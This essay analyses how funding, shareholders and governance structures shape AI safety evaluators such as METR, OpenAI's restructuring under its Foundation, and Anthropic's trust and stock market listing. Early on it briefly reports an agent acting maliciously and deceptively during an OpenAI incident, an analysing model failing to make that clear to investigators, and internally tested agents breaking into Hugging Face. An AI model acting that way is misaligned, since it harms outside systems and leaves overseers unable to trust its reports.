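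The investigators had little time to read about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI. Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case the analysing model failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, though the investigators saw no sign that this was deliberate. Readers discussed these limits under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI could redact the text and could decline to invite the same people next time. Another thought it was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

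METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of the AI analysis, which METR put at about $400,000 at list prices, or about 5% of METR's total spending in 2024. Gyges argues that tokens are as good as money because they are the main thing AI companies sell. The argument is stronger for the free tokens METR uses in its general research, which save it money it would otherwise have to raise. Tokens used to read OpenAI's own confidential transcripts are more like an expense OpenAI bears for being inspected.

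### Dependence on access

More donations would let METR buy its own tokens, but they would not get it into OpenAI's offices or give it an unreleased model to test. Companies decide that, and the terms have varied from one project to the next. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with AI companies as informal and said that it had no formal commitments to access. Some later agreements required it to submit reports for approval. Here is how three of its projects in 2026 compare:

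| Project | What METR could examine | Limits on the work or its publication |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, May | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact it |
| OpenAI investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, with access to staff | One week of events, an agreed set of questions and no access to the main model |
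| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Confidential evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers must therefore take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's stated reason suggests that competition between companies, rather than investors directly, limits what the public can learn.

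METR is unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. It wrote in the May report that it offered companies a silent exit partly because it needed good relationships with them, and that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but an evaluator that did not need companies to invite it back might have made some of these choices differently.

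Weiss advises asking which backer's departure would hurt an organisation most, but the answer is awkward for METR. It could lose any one of its many donors and carry on. If the largest AI companies all denied it access, it could still study public models, but its most distinctive work would stop.

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that such evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges doubts that METR meets these conditions. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it has worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties would normally have to decline the audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw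 the access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

Donors cannot remove that second weakness, which exists because AI companies have no legal duty to admit inspectors. One LessWrong reader suggested a law requiring AI companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents, as US transport companies must when the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash.

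### When one donor pays for much of a field

METR's many donors give it protection that many safety groups lack. Gyges describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have also brought money to METR, is another large funder. According to TNW, Coefficient has directed about $7bn across all its causes since 2014. Nearly all of it came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

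The research group Epoch AI has received large grants from a single donor, Coefficient. Its *Funders* page lists general grants from Coefficient of $8.5m in April 2025 and $22.7m in October 2026. Coefficient also gave it $2.7m in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 in July for computing. Epoch can choose which projects to fund with the general grants, but the tracker money is for a project already chosen.

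Donors can also steer a field before anyone applies for money. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* sets out what the funder thinks research on AI testing lacks, including better technical methods and rules for giving outsiders access to models. Researchers who need a grant have a reason to work on these problems. This may help the field if the list is right, and the list is at least public. But a promising idea that the main funder finds unconvincing may go unfunded, and research on a topic can stop when the funder loses interest.

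The harm from a refused grant depends on a group's savings and on how much of its budget comes from one funder. With METR's 2024 spending and reserves, a group that lost a donor covering 70% of its costs would have about eleven months to replace that donor. Many small groups have much less. AI Safety Camp, which trains people new to the field, nearly closed for lack of money. Short grants make the problem worse because a group with one year of funding must start raising the next year's within months, and it cannot honestly promise a researcher time for a three-year project.

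Even METR has had to persuade donors to fund particular projects. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told them that each of its main areas of work, including a new programme of risk assessments, could use about $5m in 2026. Donors could have turned the programme down, as investors can turn down a startup's plan, but they had no reason to ask whether the assessments would make money.

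### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some donors are also investors, which makes the two groups harder to separate. Gyges points out that Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's published list of donors does not include Coefficient, and Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient. But he traces $10m of METR's recent funding to a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research organisation. He suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits he cannot prove it.

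Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a wider complaint about the groups that offer to inspect AI companies. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the inspectors, and staff move among all three. He compares this to oil company investors paying for the groups that check oil companies. He uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

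Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Those donors can no longer profit personally from a favourable report, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the charity's future budget still depends on the value of the shares. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges shows that a donor changed a METR finding, and Bak-Coleman mainly questions whether the public can trust the arrangement.

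The financial incentive for any one evaluator is probably weak. Suppose donors' wealth consisted entirely of AI shares, and an alarming report reduced the value of those shares by 1%. An evaluator that received $20m a year from those donors might lose about $200,000 a year if they cut all their giving in proportion. A donor who cares about safety might well give more in response to the report. Friendship and future job offers seem more likely to influence an evaluator than this incentive.

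A general fall in AI shares would be a bigger problem, because it would affect every group with such donors at once. It could also come just as AI companies were cutting their own safety budgets. Safety work funded by donors who hold AI shares still depends on the fortunes of AI companies, which grants were supposed to prevent.

The sums involved grew greatly in 2026. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370bn for philanthropy. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If these donors gave away 10% of the $370bn each year, they would give about $37bn a year, more than five times what Coefficient has directed in its whole history. TNW reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, now uses a similar figure of $40bn, and that Coefficient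 is likely to receive more of this money than anyone else. If AI valuations halved, the same 10% would come to $18.5bn.

These are projections for all charitable causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Even 1% of $37bn would be $370m a year, or 45 times what METR spent in 2024. Epoch AI's much larger grant in October suggests that funders are already spending more, but it came through Coefficient, and AI company staff may not have supplied the money. A sudden increase in funding could end the cash shortages that have threatened small groups, but it would do less to relieve the shortage of experienced researchers. Groups with new money might mostly bid against one another and the AI companies for the same people.

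The new money also means that METR gives up more by banning gifts from frontier company employees, who may become the largest source of funding for its field. The ban may be hard to apply, too, because METR accepts grants from pooled funds, which combine many people's donations and choose where to send them. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund without directing the gift to METR, some of the money may still reach METR.

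Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for outside testing, arguing that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support it on the scale needed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start the fund. No single company could then punish a critical evaluator by cutting off its funding. But the industry as a whole would still be paying its own inspectors, so much of their independence would depend on who chose them and whether companies could stop contributing after a bad report.

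## OpenAI's move from charity to investor-funded company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, as METR is today. By November 2026, investors valued it at $1.25tn. Between those dates, it changed its structure twice to attract more money, and a nonprofit stayed formally in charge both times.

### From donations to investors

OpenAI's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and make sure that everyone benefited from it. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders announced pledges of $1bn from backers including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI later said that donors had given the nonprofit a little over $130m. Musk gave less than $45m and left the board in 2018.

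In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Donations had come in at roughly $40m a year, so even $1bn would have taken 25 years to raise.

The nonprofit's board still oversaw the whole organisation, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Employees moved to the for-profit subsidiary and received shares in it. The subsidiary's partnership agreement put the nonprofit's purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors would have no right to benefit from licences for any AGI that OpenAI built.

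Microsoft invested $1bn in July 2019 and another $10bn in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Including a smaller investment in between, it had committed about $13bn, or 100 times what donors had given. OpenAI could hardly have borrowed that much, because it was losing money and owned little that a lender could seize.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI became a capped-profit company, meaning that it limited investors' total return to a set multiple of what they put in. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Here is how the rule would have divided the gains on a $10m stake:

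| Value of the stake without a cap | The investor receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | $200m | Nothing |
| $1bn | $1bn | Nothing |
| $5bn | $1bn | $4bn |

A cap of 100 times the investment hardly changes a venture fund's incentives. The fund in the earlier example put $4m into its one great success and needed $290m back, which is 72.5 times its money. The cap would have let it collect up to $400m. Until its return reached that amount, the fund would have pushed for a huge exit just as hard as in an ordinary company. Above that amount, it would have had less reason to want more.

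Weiss doubts that caps restrain investors at all. He points out that many of the largest AI investors are technology companies, which often care more about getting early access to new technology or selling their own services than about the return on their shares. Microsoft is an example. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. If Microsoft kept 30 cents of each dollar after costs, it would earn $75bn from that contract, and a cap on the return on its shares would not reduce that profit.

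This objection applies to Microsoft but less to venture funds and employees, who have no cloud services to sell. Investors also acted as if the caps mattered, since several made their money conditional on a new structure. They would have had little reason to do that if they could collect the same profits in other ways.

Weiss's other objection is that capped owners may avoid financial risk, even when the risky choice is good for safety. An owner with little more to gain has no reason to give up value today for a larger prize later. Suppose the $10m stake has grown to $900m and the company has three choices, two of which are gambles with even odds:

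| Choice | What the stake might be worth | Average receipts without a cap | Average receipts with a $1bn cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after normal testing | $900m | $900m | $900m |
| Delay for extra safety work | $2.4bn or $100m | $1.25bn | $550m |
| Release with little testing | $3bn or nothing | $1.5bn | $500m |

The numbers are invented, but they support Weiss on one point, since an uncapped owner would prefer the safety delay to a normal release, while a capped owner would oppose it. However, the cap also makes the owner oppose the reckless release, which an uncapped owner would like best. A capped owner favours whatever is financially safe, so the cap's effect on the public depends on whether caution or haste is the greater financial risk for the company.

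The cap would make no difference if every value in the table were a tenth as large, because even the best outcome would be worth only $300m. OpenAI's first investors were in that position in the early years. Weiss's objection matters more for a company that has already succeeded, or for later investors with lower caps.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

The nonprofit's legal control failed in practice when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back five days later. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid with it. One director, quoted in the Harvard Law Review chapter, later said the board dismissed him to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Most of the new directors came from the upper ranks of government and the technology industry.

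The chapter explains the episode through the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift" in listed companies whose shareholders are decent people. Suppose an investor would give up $500 to stop a company from polluting a river if the choice were theirs alone. A bidder who plans to pollute offers them $50 more than their shares are worth. If their decision has only a one in 10,000 chance of settling the outcome, the expected moral cost of selling is 5 cents, so they sell, as do thousands of others who reason the same way. Boards that want to keep control then adopt the polluting strategy themselves before a bidder can.

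Hart and Zingales suggest defences that take power away from shareholders, such as a board modelled on a charitable foundation's. OpenAI already had this defence, but the Harvard Law Review chapter argues that it guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI could not quickly replace its researchers or Microsoft's computers, and it had given both the researchers and Microsoft a large stake in its future profits. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" and argues that they can push a company towards profit even when its shareholders have no votes.

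The employees had money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86bn, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The crisis put that sale in doubt, and most of the shares' value would have vanished if the staff had left for Microsoft. The threat to leave therefore makes sense as an attempt to save their shares, which would work only if the board gave in before they had to go.

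Employees could also have signed the letter for reasons unrelated to their shares. Many liked Altman, the board never gave them a detailed explanation, and few people want to be the only one in their office who hasn't signed. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. He said he regretted his part in the board's actions and wanted to reunite the company. The revolt shows that staff could overrule a board with full legal power, but it is unclear how many of them would have stayed quiet if they had not held shares.

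OpenAI's treatment of departing staff is clearer evidence that shares can discourage criticism. Until May 2024, it asked leavers to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. But people with most of their savings in the company still have a strong reason to keep quiet about any safety problem they know of.

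Employees with shares don't always put profit first, as Kokotajlo's case also shows. The "amoral drift" argument depends only on the weaker claim that most of them will when a decision threatens the whole value of the company. One such event supports this claim, but several other factors also influenced employees in the same direction.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. The nonprofit would no longer control the business. OpenAI said that, given how much money it needed to raise, investors wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure.

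Investors had written the demand for restructuring into their contracts. Those who supplied $6.6bn in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. A $40bn round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink to $20bn if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. These terms are the best evidence in OpenAI's history that investors' needs influenced its leaders, though they concern the company's structure rather than its research.

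Critics tried to stop the plan by appealing to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose. In April 2025 Page Hedley and others sent both officials an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*. The signatories included three Nobel laureates, leading AI researchers, and experts in law and finance. They argued that the plan would remove most or all of the safeguards OpenAI itself had described as important to its charitable purpose.

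OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October, after what its chair, Bret Taylor, described as nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general. In Taylor (2025), *Built to benefit everyone*, he credits those talks with several changes and believes that they improved the result. The critics kept the nonprofit's control but lost the caps:

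| | 2019 structure | Plan of late 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit's board | For-profit company | OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit |
| Investors' returns | At most 100 times their money | No limit | No limit |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | A "significant" stake | About 26%, with rights to more |
| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of profit | A balance of interests | A balance, except on safety and security |

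The Foundation may have lost or gained money in this exchange, depending on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If investors' caps had added up to $500bn, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule from a company worth $300bn, while a 26% stake would give it $78bn. If the company were worth $1.25tn, the nonprofit would have received $750bn under the old rule, against $325bn from the stake. The two amounts would be equal at a company value of about $676bn. The true total of the caps might be very different, but for any total, the exchange favours the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and the other shareholders if it becomes as valuable as its founders hoped AGI would make it.

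Musk also challenged the change in court, through a lawsuit he had filed in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. Musk was an early donor, but by then he owned a competing AI company and had a commercial reason to want OpenAI held back. The case ended in a May 2026 verdict that left the restructuring in place.

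### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation owns about 26% of the shares in the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation's shares alone would not be enough to win a vote, so its control comes from its special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the general duty of a public benefit corporation, which would let them weigh profit against risk. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require the company to take safety measures and can stop the release of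 a model. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director.

These powers are real, and few investor-funded companies have anything like them. If the committee stopped an important release, Microsoft and the staff could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. But the committee would be in a stronger position than the 2023 board, which gave staff only a vague reason for its decision, if it had evidence that the model was dangerous. It could publish that reason and might win many of the staff over.

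A power to stop releases is also limited as a safeguard, because models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. To prevent an incident like that, the committee would have to use its wider power to demand safety measures, and know enough about internal testing to recognise when they were needed.

When the restructuring took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware required at least two directors who did not, but gave OpenAI a year to comply. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, both attorneys general acknowledged worries about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. Research cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter gives these worries some support, suggesting that in companies owned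 by foundations, which are more common in Europe, some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps stop the profit motive from taking over management.

Taylor calls the arrangement the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance. Weiss's work suggests a more limited defence. If unusual structures mostly fail to restrain a company, and also deter the investors and talented staff that careful development needs, the public loses little from a simpler structure. In Weiss's evidence from 2023, a body meant to protect the mission tried to use its power and lost, but this does not show that the public would have been as safe without such a body.

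### Assets and grants

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2bn of shares in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8bn. The total of $167bn made it the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had started the year with about $14m on hand.

The Foundation has given away far less than that so far. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $2.6m of grants for 2023 in its tax filings, and OpenAI reported $7.6m for 2024. Grants rose to about $41m in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 the Foundation held at the end of the year. Nearly all of this went to community groups for purposes such as AI literacy, job training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

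The OpenAI Foundation's spending grew quickly in 2026. It had promised $25bn for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. In March it planned to spend at least $1bn within a year on those two areas, as well as on economic research and community programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By December it had approved $1bn of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Even if all of those grants counted towards the promised $25bn, they would make up only 4% of it.

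Much of this money supports causes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125m for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50m. The resilience programme does cover the safety of AI models, and Taylor says it will fund independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. A group that used this money to test OpenAI's models would depend on the company's largest charitable owner.

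US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation's $167bn would be about $8.4bn. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the Foundation still counts as a public charity, which exempts it from this rule. Its slow start also has innocent explanations, since it owns shares in an unlisted company, has little cash, and needed staff before it could choose good projects. These explanations become weaker as it sells shares and hires people.

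The Foundation's wealth also affects how independently it can oversee the company. A mission guardian is supposed to have no financial stake, but the Foundation's future grants depend almost entirely on OpenAI's share price. If it stopped a release and OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7bn on paper, or 40 times its grants for 2025. Taylor presents this link as a strength because more commercial success means more money for good causes. The link also gives directors a respectable reason to let a release go ahead. This incentive may be weak in practice, since the Foundation could lose most of its wealth and still pay the full $25bn.

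### The delayed stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852bn, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A listing would make it much easier for the Foundation, employees and investors to sell shares. Inside Philanthropy says it is unusual for a charity to steer a company through a listing.

In a September 2026 interview, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He defended the company's complicated structure, arguing that it must be able to make decisions that are not obviously good for its shareholders. He also said OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to give safety work time to advance.

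Safety was probably not OpenAI's original reason for delaying its IPO, though it may have become a further reason by September. OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Shares in SpaceX had also fallen soon after its listing, and markets were unsettled. The reason matters because a delay for safety would be an important case of a company putting its mission ahead of its investors.

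OpenAI still needed investors' money after the delay. By the end of September it was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11bn at a valuation of $1.25tn (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a later CNBC figure of $15bn in total, half of what OpenAI had sought.

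OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50bn a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes, which also covers the Foundation in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A company with flat revenue and large computing bills has to keep raising money from investors, which gives them the kind of leverage Weiss describes, even without a vote on what OpenAI releases.

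### Safety teams, commitments and investors

OpenAI weakened or dropped several safety commitments as it grew. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, OpenAI closed another team, which advised on the world's readiness for AGI.

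Leike's complaint fits the crowding-out claim well, because it describes products taking resources from safety research, but it is weaker evidence about who was responsible. Nobody has produced a message from an investor asking OpenAI to withhold resources from the team. ChatGPT's users needed the same scarce chips, managers wanted to stay ahead of Google, and the team's best-known leader had just tried to remove the chief executive. A nonprofit with a product as popular as ChatGPT might have had the same dispute over chips.

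In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous AI capabilities. The new version allows it to relax some requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Investors might welcome this rule, but its stated trigger is a competitor's behaviour. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

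OpenAI's shift away from open source suited both safety and commercial motives. The nonprofit's founding certificate stated that it would seek to make its technology open source "when applicable". OpenAI kept GPT-3 and its later leading models closed and sold access to them. It said this made misuse easier to control, which is a serious safety argument. Selling access also created the business that attracted investors.

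The evidence against investors is strongest on OpenAI's structure. They set deadlines for it to restructure, and it removed the caps on their returns. They didn't get everything they wanted, because two public officials with legal power over the nonprofit insisted that the nonprofit keep control. The evidence links the safety teams' problems more directly to management and a shortage of computing power than to any investor. Investors may still have contributed indirectly, since a company that has promised very rapid growth will find it hard to spare a fifth of its chips for research that brings in no revenue.

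## Anthropic's public benefit trust and stock market listing

Anthropic has sold shares to investors since its founding in 2021, so it had no charity to convert or profit caps to remove. It is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is responsible for protecting its mission. The trust has up to five members, who elect most of Anthropic's directors and have no claim on its profits. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its founders also gained a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote. Public investors supplied more than $90bn and received very little control.

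### From a $124m round to the stock market

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long paid for research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124m in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also took part. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Tallinn among the early backers who stood to gain from a listing.

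The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic the same year and later collapsed. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake of about 8% in 2024 for a reported $884m, which implies that Anthropic was worth about $11bn. At the listing price it was worth roughly $1.4tn, more than 120 times as much.

| Date | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Investors led by Tallinn | $124m |
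| May 2026 | Private investors, valuing Anthropic at $965bn | $65bn |
| November 2026 | Public investors | $93.5bn |
| November 2026 | Seven technology companies | $26bn |

Anthropic priced the first 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3bn, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The banks handling the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million, bringing the public offering to $93.5bn, as Anthropic (2026) announced the next day. About $2bn of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117bn after fees from the public and private sales together.

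Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Any such discount did not stop the company's value from rising by nearly half between May and November.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic made a loss of about $80bn, mostly on paper. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that would turn into shares. As its value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8bn, 45% more than in the second.

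### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its final prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, lists about $900bn of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7bn is due in the year after 30 September 2026. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417bn of future leases in the October version of the prospectus.

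Anthropic would take in about $67bn over four quarters at its third-quarter revenue rate, slightly less than its commitments for that year, before any other costs. But Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131bn before the listing, so it would have had about $248bn afterwards. That would cover about three and a half years of commitments at that year's rate, even with no revenue.

Those savings protect Anthropic from the kind of threat Weiss describes, because it is not about to run out of cash. However, $248bn covers little more than a quarter of the $900bn. Customers, lenders or new shareholders must supply the rest over the coming years, so Anthropic has committed itself to rapid growth. A year's pause would be expensive even if every shareholder approved.

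Some of the suppliers waiting for this money are also shareholders. The seven buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10bn and AMD's of $2.5bn replaced financing they had already promised, so only about $13.5bn of the $26bn was new. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%.

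These companies' new shares carry no general vote, and neither do Amazon's and Google's earlier holdings. Their influence is more likely to come through contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30bn of funding depend on revenue targets. Delaying a release for safety could then cost Anthropic financing as well as sales. Broadcom offers up to $42bn of credit for chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being payable in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65bn.

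These terms reward growth regardless of the supplier's views on safety. But Zinner points out that the existence of contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### How the trust and the founders share control

Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of shares, which the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

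| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
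| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it appears in the table. The trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders were expected to control.

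If the trustees wanted to delay a model that the founders wanted to release, and each side's three directors followed its wishes, the seventh director would decide. The trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent, and the founders could not appoint a loyalist unless the trust nominated them. An empty seat might help the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive broke ties on the board under the charter in force before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was vacant that October.

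The directors have their own legal duties, so they can also disagree with whoever chose them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine directors' everyday decisions. Trustees who disagree with the board have to go through the effort of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

The trustees have some influence between elections. They receive advance notice of certain decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and can ask the company for information. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can stop a release itself.

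However, Anthropic's trustees have less of a financial stake in Anthropic than the OpenAI Foundation has in OpenAI, because the trust's single share would be worth nothing to them even if Anthropic's value doubled. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors after notifying the nominating committee.

In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees may be well placed to notice a conflict of interest, but they will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

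The founders' special share is meant to protect management from the stock market, according to two people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A Reuters article, carried by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), quotes the reason given in the filing, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

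If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share follows the Class A vote. The founders' share of the vote lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. The trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's structure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that founder control of this sort is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

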